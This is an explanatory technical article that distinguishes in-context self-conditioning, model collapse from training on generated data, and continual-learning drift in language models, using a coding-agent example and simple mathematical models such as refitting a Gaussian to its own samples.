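# In-context self-conditioning, model collapse and continual-learning drift: how they differ

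## What changes in each process: the context, the training data or the weights

In-context self-conditioning, model collapse and continual-learning drift are three ways a language model's behaviour can worsen or shift. In self-conditioning, a model reads its own earlier output and continues in the same way, while its weights stay the same. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained on data that earlier models generated. Continual-learning drift is unintended change in one model's abilities or dispositions as its developer keeps training it in successive rounds. The three can look alike from outside, since in each case a system does badly at a job it used to do well, but they have different causes, and a repair works only if it addresses the right one.

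### Weights, tokens, context and sampling

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The function works on tokens, pieces of text usually longer than a character and shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The context is all the text a model reads before it produces its next token. Krishnamurthy puts its maximum length, the context window, at around 100,000 tokens.

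Given a context, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The setting τ is called the temperature. In a vocabulary of two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the first token has a 73% chance at τ = 1 and an 88% chance at τ = 0.5, and its chance approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. A low temperature therefore makes output more predictable and makes rare continuations even rarer. This is harmless in a single answer but matters when the output is used as training data.

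After sampling a token, the program appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, and from the second pass onward the model's input includes its own output. Krishnamurthy notes that once generation starts, the user's prompt is simply the first part of the sequence and has no special status.

Agents, which are models that can run commands and read the results, have a larger version of the same loop. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes it as Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), meaning that each step appends the latest action a and the resulting observation o to the context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the context holds every message, every file the agent reads and every command output, and one debugging session can fill tens of thousands of tokens.

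### The three loops

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, describe a model's behaviour as a policy π(· | c, θ), the probability of each possible output given the context c and the weights θ. (The notation is very slightly adapted.) If the architecture stays the same, past experience can affect later behaviour only by way of c or θ. Self-conditioning works through c:

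yₜ ~ p(y | cₜ, θ), then cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ yₜ, with θ constant

The model produces an output y, the program appends y to the context, and the next output depends on it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest that mistakes in the context can lead to more mistakes, because training rewards a model for predicting the likeliest continuation of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a run of mistakes. Accuracy can also fall because a context is long, whatever it contains. To separate the two effects, they edited the history that a fixed model read, filling it with correct answers or with a chosen share of errors. Even after a flawless history, accuracy at the hundredth turn was below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and this additional fall is self-conditioning. "In-context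 drift" covers both effects, along with any other change in behaviour over a long context while the weights stay fixed.

Model collapse runs through a dataset:

Dₙ₊₁ ~ p(· | θₙ), then θₙ₊₁ = fit(Dₙ₊₁)

Model n generates the data, and a developer fits model n + 1 to them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, introduced the best-known definition of model collapse, "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", though other researchers use different criteria. Their general version of the loop mixes the newest model's output, data from the previous generation and original data in proportions α, β and γ, which add up to 1. The loop above is the extreme case α = 1. The damage starts with sampling, because a finite sample misses some rare items. The next model isn't trained on those items, so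 they are even less likely to appear in the data for the model after it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, add that a low temperature speeds up the loss because it removes rare items from the generated text before training begins.

In continual learning, the weights of one model take a further training step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ; Dₖ)

The loss L measures the model's error on the new data Dₖ. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the update moves the weights a small step, scaled by η, in the opposite direction. A real training round consists of many such steps. The formula is the same whether the data are text written by people, measurements or the output of a model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical setting, in which tasks arrive one after another and the developer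 has little or no access to the data of earlier tasks.

The update contains no term for those earlier tasks, so a step that helps with the new data can leave the loss on an old task A, L_A(θₖ₊₁), far above its previous value, L_A(θₖ) (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens when new training alters the weights that an earlier ability depended on. Continual-learning drift is a broader term that also covers changes in dispositions. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, in which training on a sequence of new tasks eroded instruction following and safety behaviour as well as general ability.

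Self-conditioning requires no training. Model collapse is defined by where the training data come from and continual learning by when the weights change, so one system can show both. A company that fine-tunes a single model every month on text the model wrote the month before is doing continual learning on generated data, and Xie and Hu count this kind of repeated fine-tuning as part of the same self-consuming loop.

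A model can train on its own output, as in model collapse, and on a sequence of tasks, as in continual-learning drift, without getting worse. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B through 109 tasks in four environments, including 22 issues from one software repository. The model learned only from its own attempts and the environments' feedback. Mean success was 28.8% with no adaptation. It rose to 49.4% with the best method for keeping past attempts in the context, and to 51.6% when the researchers also updated the weights with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that favours attempts scoring above their group's average. The model generated all the attempts, but tests and other graders judged them, so information from outside the model entered at every round. The task streams were short and the score measured success on new tasks in the same environment, so the experiment is weak evidence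 about whether abilities might erode elsewhere.

| | Self-conditioning | Model collapse | Continual-learning drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text that the model reads | The data for the next model, and through them its weights | The weights of one model |
| Where the change is stored | In the context | In datasets, then in the weights of successors | In the weights |
| Is generated data required? | Yes, in the context, as the model's own earlier output | Yes, in the training data | No |
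| How long it lasts | Until the text leaves the context | As long as developers keep training on the data; it can grow with each generation | Until a later update or a return to older weights |
| Who inherits it | Later steps of the same session | Any model trained on the data, whoever builds it | Every new session of the updated model, and any model derived from it |
| What would undo it | Removing or replacing the text, or a new context with better instructions | Training again with enough original data | Restoring earlier weights, or retraining with older data mixed in |

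The last row needs explaining, since Shumailov and colleagues call the defects of collapse "irreversible" and Xie and Hu consider recovery nearly impossible. That is true for someone who has only the collapsed model and its output, because nobody can reconstruct the missing rare cases from them. But a developer who kept the original data can still train a sound model on it.

### One coding agent in all three processes

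Suppose a company uses a coding agent on a repository where one function takes a timeout in milliseconds. Early in a session, the agent writes a call with the value 30, as if the unit were seconds. That call is now in the context, and the agent copies the pattern in its next three calls. The weights have not changed. A colleague's new session starts without the mistake, unless the agent reads the files left from the first session.

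After the user points out the error, the context contains both the old value and the correction. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations and agent logs in which a value had changed, and found that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answered with the outdated one. When open-source models gave the old value, the researchers could often still read the new one from the models' internal state, which means that in those cases the models had encoded the correction but failed to use it.

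Error messages do not reliably stop a model from repeating a failed action either. Gumaan measured how likely six small models were to choose a particular action from a fixed set of four. The probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after that action's failure was added to the transcript. The presence of the action's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. These models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind commercial coding agents. The copying effect weakened with size even within that range, so the figures should not be applied to larger systems.

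Gumaan's least successful remedy was to delete the failed attempt and let the model retry from the earlier context. Exact repeats became more frequent, because a model that always picks its most likely output will give the same output for the same context. More generally, the context for a retry needs some change besides the removal of the mistake. This fits Anthropic's advice to Claude Code users, which is to clear the session after two failed corrections and write a better first prompt that includes what they have learned. In this case, the prompt would state that timeouts are in milliseconds.

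Suppose the company also fine-tunes the agent each month on newly resolved tickets, all written and solved by its engineers. Almost all of June's tickets concern the web interface. In July the agent is better at interface work and worse at database migrations, for every user and in every new session. Generated text played no part in this change, and clearing a session does not undo it. The company can go back to May's weights and lose the gains from June's tickets, or mix older tickets into the next round of fine-tuning.

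The agent's monthly score on old tickets could stay flat while the agent is still forgetting, if repair offsets the loss. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) describes a similar pattern in speech-recognition models fine-tuned on dialect and tested on standard Mandarin. Their error rate on Mandarin rose sharply, recovered quickly and then levelled off. When the researchers bypassed the initial damage, errors on Mandarin still climbed later in training. They concluded that repair and forgetting had both continued while the error rate was level, and had partly cancelled out.

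If June's tickets had included the agent's patches with the wrong timeouts, the monthly update would have carried the session's mistake into the weights. The update would then also have been one iteration of the model-collapse loop.

Finally, the company publishes its repository, and a year later a different developer, who may not know the agent existed, trains a new model on public code that includes thousands of the agent's files. The new model shares no weights or session with the agent, but timeouts in seconds are now common in its training data, and idioms the agent seldom used are rarer than they would be in code written by people. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies this unintentional influence between models through data. The company cannot undo it by clearing sessions or restoring weights, because it no longer controls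 the published files.

Model collapse is a loss that compounds as each model's output trains the next, whereas a model that inherits one mistake has simply learned from bad data. Xie and Hu make a similar distinction between collapse and subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait, such as a preference for owls in the example they describe, from a teacher's output that has no apparent connection with it. Subliminal learning can happen in a single round of training, the trait may be harmless, and the effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

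### How "forgetting", "collapse" and "drift" mislead

These processes are easy to mix up because the word "forgetting" is used for all three. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may start "forgetting" (its quotation marks) earlier instructions as its context fills. Shumailov and colleagues write that collapsing models forget the true distribution of the data, but in the same article they describe catastrophic forgetting as a fundamentally different setting.

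Krishnamurthy warns against confusing catastrophic forgetting with the loss of early text from the context window. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new tasks changes the weights and damages old abilities. During ordinary generation, the weights do not change, but early text loses its influence once it falls outside the context window, which is a fixed limit of the architecture. If the instruction about milliseconds has dropped out of a long session, the user can paste it in again. Pasting in an instruction is much less likely to restore the migration skills that June's fine-tuning damaged.

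In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting broadly, as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions when it updates. They apply the definition to continual learning, reinforcement learning and generative models trained on their own output. Its generality lets them prove, for instance, that exact Bayesian inference adapts without forgetting. But their formalism counts weights, memory buffers and anything else the learner holds as part of its state, so an engineer can't tell from this measure alone whether to clear a buffer or restore the weights.

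"Collapse" has at least four other uses. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* applies it to the sudden early damage in a single fine-tuning run. In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026), it means a network's internal representations shrink into fewer dimensions as it learns more tasks. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) uses it for a drop in accuracy when worked examples are added to the context of a model that reads images and text. This drop involves neither training nor the model's own output, so it is neither model collapse nor self-conditioning. Xie and Hu also exclude "neural collapse", a regular geometric pattern that forms late in the training of classifiers and is often beneficial.

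"Drift" is used even more loosely. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) uses it for changes in a model's internal representations after weight updates. Guo and colleagues use "attention drift" for a model with fixed weights that gives too much attention to old values in its context. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "context drift" for the divergence that builds up over a conversation, which levelled off in the paper's tests. *Agent Drift* (2026) groups three explanations under one name: contexts that fill with irrelevant material, inputs unlike the training data, and outputs that return as inputs. Clearing the context would help with the first and third, but it would do little for an agent whose specialised subject matter was unlike its training data from the start.

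The term "continual learning" now covers more than weight updates. Hou and colleagues extend it to memories, skill libraries and interaction rules outside the model, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that only rewrite prompts with methods that train weights. An agent that only rewrites its prompt cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting in Krishnamurthy's sense, because its weights don't change.

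Roitman warns against confusing two causes of degradation, catastrophic forgetting and the "alignment tax", because "confusing them leads to wrong mitigation strategies." The alignment tax is the drop in raw capability that can accompany training for safe and preferred answers. Both causes involve weight updates, so the warning applies even within one of the three processes. To distinguish them, Roitman suggests trying to recover the lost ability with careful prompting or a few worked examples. If the ability returns, the training had suppressed it, and the remedy is to loosen the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference version. If it does not return, and the model has also become worse at predicting its original kind of training text, forgetting is the likelier cause, and the remedy is to mix 5–10% of the original data back in.

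The distinction is less sharp than Roitman makes it. He describes forgotten knowledge as destroyed, but Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which part of the measured forgetting was recoverable. The advice to diagnose before treating still holds, and it matters more when the possible causes are different processes. Hou and colleagues list generative replay among the classical remedies for forgetting. When the developer has no access to the old data, a model generates imitations of it for the next round of training. This may protect old abilities, but it also puts generated data into the training set, which is a necessary condition for model collapse.

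## Mathematical models of the three processes

Simple mathematical models can show how each process makes a system worse, and how fast. They leave out almost everything about real language models, so their numbers are only illustrations, but they make it possible to state the differences between the processes exactly.

### Errors with and without feedback

Suppose a model carries out a long task step by step and gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Setting pᵗ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes with probability s:

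H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never repairs a mistake, so one error fails the whole task. At s = 0.5, the formula gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points multiplies the length by about ten. The length also depends heavily on the required success rate. At p = 0.99, a user who needs a 90% success rate can only assign tasks of about 10 steps.

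In this model, errors add up, but an error doesn't make later errors more likely. The hundredth step is as reliable as the first, and long tasks fail simply because they have many steps. Evidence of drift therefore has to come from a fall in single-step accuracy, since a low success rate on long tasks can occur without drift. Sinha and colleagues measured single-step accuracy and found that it fell over the course of the task.

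Self-conditioning adds the feedback. The following toy model is an illustration with made-up constants:

P(error at step t + 1) = a + b · fₜ

The the probability of an error at step t + 1 is a + b·fₜ, where fₜ is the fraction of the first t steps that were wrong, starting at f₀ = 0. The error rate after a clean history is a, and b is the strength of the feedback. If the error rate settles at r, then r = a + b·r, so r = a / (1 − b) as long as b is below 1. With a = 0.01, the long-run error rate is 0.02 for b = 0.5 and 0.10 for b = 0.9.

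Strong feedback gives a high limit, but the expected error rate approaches it very slowly, with the distance shrinking roughly as t^−(1−b). For b = 0.5, the expected error rate at step 101 is 0.019, almost the final value. For b = 0.9, it is 0.047 at step 101 and still only 0.066 after 10,000 steps. Researchers who run only a few hundred steps could easily conclude that the error rate rises without limit or that it has already levelled off.

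The feedback has no effect on the first error. As long as every step has been right, fₜ is zero and the error probability is a, whatever the value of b. The chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake is therefore still one half, and the task-length formula still holds. This kind of self-conditioning only matters in tasks that tolerate some errors or allow the model to repair them, and measuring it requires scoring steps after the first mistake. Sinha and colleagues do this by counting a step as correct if the model updated its running total correctly, even when the total was already wrong.

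Clearing the context resets fₜ to zero and returns the error rate to 0.01 at once, because a and b are properties of the weights, which haven't changed. The rate then climbs again as new mistakes enter the new context. A user who cleared the context after every mistake would keep the rate at 0.01.

The toy model ignores the effect of context length and exaggerates early mistakes. If the first step is wrong, the fraction is 1, and for b = 0.9 the second step fails with probability 0.91. The model does level off, though, which resembles the bounded drift that *Drift No More?* found in conversations.

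### Refitting a Gaussian to its own samples

The standard small example of model collapse uses a Gaussian (a bell curve), which has only a mean and a variance to learn. The real distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer draws n samples from it and uses their mean and variance to define the next Gaussian. The developer then discards the samples, draws n new ones from the new Gaussian, and repeats the procedure.

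Each refit moves the mean by a random sampling error. Nothing pulls the mean back, so the errors add up like the steps of a random walk. Ott's (2025) mathematics master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, proves that after t generations the expected squared distance of the mean from its starting point is t/n, in units of the original variance. With n = 100 and t = 100, this equals 1, so the mean has typically moved a distance comparable to the original standard deviation. After a single fit to 100 real samples, the expected squared distance is only 0.01.

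Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the average variance over many independent chains of refits stays at 1. Yet Ott proves that in any single chain the variance goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel when multiplied. For example, 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The logarithm of the factor is about −1/(n − 1) on average, so after 100 generations with n = 100 the typical variance is about e^−1.01, or 0.36.

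At that point, about two thirds of individual chains have a variance between 0.09 and 1.5, and roughly a quarter have a variance above the original 1. Most chains narrow, but a small number of very wide ones keep the average variance at 1.

Narrowing removes rare events first. In the original Gaussian, 4.6% of values are more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance shrinks to 0.36 and the mean stays where it was, only 0.09% of values fall outside the same limits, about fifty times fewer. The middle of the distribution looks much as it did before.

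Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove a similar result for a Gaussian with a known mean. The expected squared error of the variance, in units of the original variance squared, is (1 + 2/n)ᵗ − 1. This grows without limit as t increases, but the probability that the variance is below any given positive number approaches 1. For n = 100 and t = 100, the expected squared error is 6.2, mostly because of a few chains with a huge variance. The average error is therefore a poor guide to what a developer, who has only one chain, is likely to see.

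The mean's expected squared distance from the real mean keeps growing, but Ott proves that in almost every chain the mean eventually settles, because it moves less at each step as the variance shrinks. Whether this is model collapse depends on the definition. Such a chain collapses if the criterion is vanishing variance, but not if the criterion is that the distance from the real distribution grows without limit. Ott, following a survey by Schaeffer and colleagues, counts at least eight definitions in use.

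Bigger samples slow the process. If generation i uses nᵢ samples, the mean's expected squared distance from its original value is the sum of the terms 1/nᵢ, and Ott proves that the variance vanishes if and only if this sum is infinite. Sample sizes that stay constant or grow linearly therefore don't prevent collapse. Xu and colleagues show that growth as t^(1+s), where t is the generation number and s is any number above zero, is enough for an unbiased estimate, and that a substantially biased one requires faster growth. In their simplest example, in which only the mean is unknown, starting with n samples and doubling the sample size each generation limits the expected squared error to 2/n, twice that of a single fit to real data.

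Ott sums up his condition as growth faster than linear, but some faster-than-linear growth is still too slow. He simulated 500 chains of 2,000 generations each, with the sample size growing like i·log(i), which he took to be fast enough, and found almost no collapse. But the sum of 1/(i·log(i)) is also infinite, so by his own theorem those chains eventually lose their variance too. The sum grows too slowly for this to show up within 2,000 generations.

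Because a random walk sometimes moves toward the truth, a model trained on generated data can be more accurate than one trained on real data. Xu and colleagues also study how often this happens. When only the mean is unknown and every sample has the same size, a short calculation shows that the second fit has a probability of arctan(2)/π, or about 35%, of being closer to the truth than the first. An improvement after one round of training on generated data is therefore weak evidence that repeating the process is safe.

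### Replacing and accumulating data

Suppose the developer now adds each new batch to all the earlier ones, including the original real batch, instead of replacing the data at every generation. The k-th batch then makes up 1/k of the data, so it moves the mean only 1/k as far as it did under replacement. Its contribution to the squared distance falls to 1/k² of what it was. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the expected squared distance never exceeds about 1.64/n, however many generations follow. Ott also proves that the expected variance has a positive limit, which is 0.98 of the original variance for n = 100.

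For batches of 100 samples, the two regimes compare as follows:

| Generations | Mean's expected squared distance, replacing | Mean's expected squared distance, accumulating | Typical variance, replacing | Expected variance, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.00004 | 0.98 |

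By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the accumulated data is real. The model is protected because the real data is never removed and each new batch has less influence than the one before.

Linear regression gives the same contrast. In Ott's version, a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation receives T fresh sets of inputs from the real distribution, the previous model supplies the answers, and random noise with variance σ² is added to them. If each new model trains only on the newest answers, the expected error after t generations is

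t · σ²d / (T − d − 1)

which grows in proportion to t. If the answers accumulate, the expected error is

σ²d · Σₖ 1 / (k(kT − d − 1)), summed over k from 1 to t

which has a finite limit. With d = 10 and T = 111, the error after 100 generations is 10σ² in the first case and 0.16σ² in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of this kind for models that see the same inputs in every generation. Ott extends it to new inputs and proves that the weights of an individual chain converge. In both versions the inputs stay real and only the answers come from a model. That resembles a chatbot answering real users' questions more than it resembles a model that writes its own training text from scratch.

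Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, ask how far the protection extends beyond these special cases. They start with n real samples and let each generation add n generated ones. Every model is a maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the member of some family of distributions that gives the accumulated data the highest probability. They prove that accumulation works if the family meets three kinds of condition:

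- Different parameter settings give different distributions, all the distributions allow the same set of possible outcomes, and the true parameters are not at the edge of the permitted range.
- Near the true parameters, the logarithm of the probability changes smoothly: its gradient is rarely large, and its second and third derivatives are bounded.
- The data carry some information about every parameter. In technical terms, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data pin down each combination of parameters, is above zero.

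Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the parameters θ of generation T and the true ones θ* is limited:

‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ C · √(ln(4d/δ) / n), provided that n ≥ c · (ln T + 1)² · ln²(7dT/δ)

Here d is the number of parameters. The bound on the distance doesn't contain T. The number of generations affects only the required batch size, through logarithms. For 100 generations, a billion parameters and δ = 0.05, the expression multiplying c is about 29,000, which is much smaller than the training set of a language model. But the theorem gives no value for c, which depends on how smooth the family is.

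Accumulation can fail when these conditions do not hold. For any sample size n, Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions in which the first fit is excellent and the second is badly wrong with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n samples falls slightly short of 1, and the family is built so that a fit to this gap also puts a probability of about 1/(4n) on the interval from 2 to 3. When the next n samples are drawn from the first fit, there is a fair chance that at least one lands in that interval. The family also contains distributions with an extremely narrow spike somewhere in the interval. A spike placed on the stray sample gives it an enormous likelihood, so the second fit puts far too much weight on the spike, even though all the real data are still in the training set.

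In a second construction, one fixed family collapses for every sample size n, and the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as log(log(n)). Both families could be learned from real data alone. They are artificial, and in both a tiny change of parameters can produce a very different distribution. Barzilai and Shamir think collapse this fast is unlikely without such abrupt jumps.

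They also argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. This is plausible for the requirement about possible outcomes, since a language model gives every token some probability, but more doubtful for the third condition. In many networks, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The data therefore carry no information about that direction in weight space, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The theorem doesn't cover these networks as it stands, though it might if all equivalent weight settings were treated as one.

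All of these results also assume that the generated data are fair samples from the model. Sampling at a temperature below 1 breaks this assumption. For the Gaussian, temperature τ multiplies the variance of the samples by τ. At τ = 0.9, with unlimited samples in every batch, the variance after 100 generations is about 0.00003 if the developer replaces the data. If the data accumulate, the variance is 0.66 and keeps falling very slowly towards zero, because accumulation averages out random errors but not errors that are always in the same direction.

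Another protection is to keep the share of real data constant. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, analyse a loop in which every training set contains a fixed proportion α of original real data. Part of their bound on the error is the shift that one generation introduces, multiplied by

(1 − (1 − α)ⁱ) / α

after i generations. With 10% real data this factor never exceeds 10. With 1% it is 63 after 100 generations and approaches 100. As α goes to zero it becomes i, so the bound grows by the same amount every generation. The bound also requires what Fu and colleagues call recursive stability: changing one example in the original data must have only a small effect on the model's output many generations later.

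This analysis allows for the worst case, in which the shifts all point the same way, so it is more pessimistic than Barzilai and Shamir's theorem, in which random errors partly cancel. For accumulating data, Fu and colleagues' bound contains the factor i!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to i, so it is useful only for a few generations.

None of these mathematical models accounts for developers testing a new model before releasing it. Ott points out that companies rarely deploy a model that does worse than its predecessor, and that users prefer to generate text with better models. He regards his results as a kind of worst case without safeguards.

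### Forgetting with one weight and two tasks

Forgetting requires neither generated data nor sampling error. Take a model with a single weight w and two tasks whose losses are

L_A(w) = w² / 2 and L_B(w) = (w − 1)² / 2

A weight of w = 0 solves task A perfectly, and w = 1 solves task B perfectly. After training on A has brought the weight to 0, the developer trains only on B. One gradient step with η = 0.1 moves the weight to 0.1, which lowers the loss on B from 0.5 to 0.405 and raises the loss on A from 0 to 0.005. After ten steps, the weight is 0.65 and the loss on A is 0.21. When training on B is complete, the loss on A is 0.5.

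For a model with many weights θ and a small update Δ, the change in the old task's loss is approximately

L_A(θ + Δ) − L_A(θ) ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of L_A and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If training on A had reached a minimum, g is zero and only the second term remains. For a single gradient step on task B, Δ = −η∇L_B, so the increase is

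½ η² (∇L_B)ᵀ H (∇L_B)

In the one-weight example, H is 1 and ∇L_B is −1, so the increase is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005, as above. If training on A stops short of the minimum, the first term also matters. It is negative when the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, and a step on B then improves A too.

The direction of an update can matter far more than its size. Suppose H has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 0.01 along another. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 raises it by only 0.00005. For small updates, the KL divergence between the old and new models has the same quadratic form, with the Fisher information matrix in place of H, so the divergence is a natural candidate for predicting forgetting.

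With only one weight, the tasks conflict and no setting solves both. Forgetting can also occur when a solution to both exists. Let L_A = w₁²/2 and L_B = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/2. The setting w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 solves both tasks, but a model that starts at (0, 0) and trains only on B moves both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where B is solved and A has a loss of 0.125. Mixing in any positive share of data from A reduces the final loss on A to zero, because training then converges to (0, 1). In the one-weight model, a 10% share of data from A reduces the final loss on A only from 0.5 to 0.405. How well old data protect an old ability therefore depends on whether a single setting of the weights can solve both tasks.

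A larger sample of task B's data does not reduce forgetting. The forgetting calculation already assumes that both losses are known exactly, so more data for task B would only make the model converge more precisely to w = 1. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, larger samples slow the decline, and with unlimited samples at temperature 1 the loop would do no damage.

### "Context collapse" and examples that the model wrote

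In his thesis, Ott proposes extending the concept of model collapse to long reasoning. He gave a word problem about the profit from renovating a house to DeepSeek-R1 8B, a fairly small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model began sensibly by planning to add the repair costs to the purchase price, then reread the question and started producing strings of unrelated words. Ott calls this "context collapse". He suggests that poor tokens accumulate in the context and destabilise what follows, much as training on generated data degrades later models.

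Ott proves nothing about context collapse. The theorems in the thesis concern the refitting of Gaussians and regressions, and a separate chapter covers how simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn from examples in their context. Ott gives one transcript as an example of context collapse, with no comparison that could separate the effect of bad tokens from that of length or sampling settings. He connects the idea to other researchers' findings on "overthinking", in which longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. These findings are compatible with context collapse, but they could also have another explanation, since a hard problem can produce both a long chain of reasoning and a wrong answer.

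Ott's most dramatic results are also a poor analogy for a context, because they come from replacing data, where the original sample disappears after one generation. A context keeps its original prompt and adds everything the model writes. This is much closer to accumulating data, and Ott's theorems predict no collapse in that case. A prompt of 100 tokens makes up only 1% of the context after 9,900 tokens of reasoning, but it is still there, just as the first batch of real data is still there after 100 generations of accumulation. The situation moves towards replacement if the prompt drops out of the context window, or if an agent replaces its history with a summary it wrote itself.

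But the guarantee for accumulation doesn't carry over to contexts either, because it depends on a fitting procedure in which the k-th batch has only 1/k of the influence. A language model with fixed weights doesn't refit anything, and the tokens in its context need not have equal influence. It may give most of its attention to the last few sentences. Experiments on fixed models are therefore needed to determine whether a long chain of reasoning degrades, and why.

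Fu and colleagues do prove something about a fixed transformer that reads its own output. Their model receives n examples of inputs with correct labels in its context and predicts labels for new inputs. Those predictions, mixed with a share α of the real examples, become the examples in the next prompt, and the procedure repeats without any weight update. Changing one of the original examples alters the output after i generations by at most an amount proportional to

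(1 − α)ⁱ · B^((i+1)L) / (2n + 1)

where L is the number of layers and B grows with the size of the attention weights. The real examples shrink the effect at every generation, and the layers can magnify it.

Fu and colleagues write in their abstract that "even a constant-sized proportion of real data ensures convergence", but that proportion can be very close to 1. Over many generations, their condition requires the share of real data, α, to be about 1 − B^−L, where L is the number of layers, B is (1 + 2b)·e^(2b), and b is an upper limit on the size of the attention weights. With six layers, the required share is 90% for b = 0.1 and above 99.999999% for b = 1. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary, so real transformers could be stable with much less real data, though the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

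In the last step of the analysis, a separate learner trains on the mixed examples, and Fu and colleagues bound the gap between its training error and its error on real data. The setting combines two of the processes. Generated labels return through the context of a model with fixed weights, and any damage then enters another model's weights through its training data. The setting still differs greatly from an agent's session, because each generation begins with a new prompt of fixed size and the inputs are always real.

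### Context as a rank-1 change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that reading a context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change to its weights. One might therefore conclude that self-conditioning is a form of continual learning.

Their theorem concerns one block of a transformer. An attention layer A combines the current token x with the context C, and passes the result to a small neural network whose first layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let Y be the part of the context to remove, and write C∖Y for the rest. The attention layer's output is A(C, x) with the full context and A(C∖Y, x) without Y. As long as the latter isn't zero, the block gives exactly the same output without Y if one replaces W by W + ΔW, where

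ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(C∖Y, x)] · A(C∖Y, x)ᵀ / ‖A(C∖Y, x)‖²

The change ΔW has rank 1, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. Of all the changes that give the first layer the same result, it has the smallest sum of squared entries. Multiplying W + ΔW by A(C∖Y, x) gives W·A(C, x), because the last two factors cancel. For an example with single numbers instead of matrices, let W be 2, and let the attention output be 1 without Y and 1.5 with it. Then ΔW is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1 = 1, and (2 + 1) × 1 equals 2 × 1.5.

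*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to a more realistic architecture with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers. In this version, one of the bias terms (constants the network adds to its results) has to change along with W. Innocenti and Achour checked the equations on a five-layer transformer trained on small regression problems, and the predicted and actual outputs matched closely.

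The equivalence is exact, but Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the computer never calculates or stores it. ΔW describes what the attention layer has already done. It also depends on the current token x, so each token in the same session has its own ΔW, and no single set of altered weights corresponds to "the model after reading this context". When Y leaves the context, A(C, x) and A(C∖Y, x) become equal, so the bracket in the formula is zero and ΔW vanishes. In catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, the stored weights change by a single Δ, which is the same for every token.

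Dherin and colleagues also show that adding context tokens one at a time produces a series of implicit changes with the form of gradient descent, but they note that one can rewrite any series of additive changes in that form. For a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, the series amounts to one actual step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This shows that a transformer could learn from its context in this way, but not that trained language models do.

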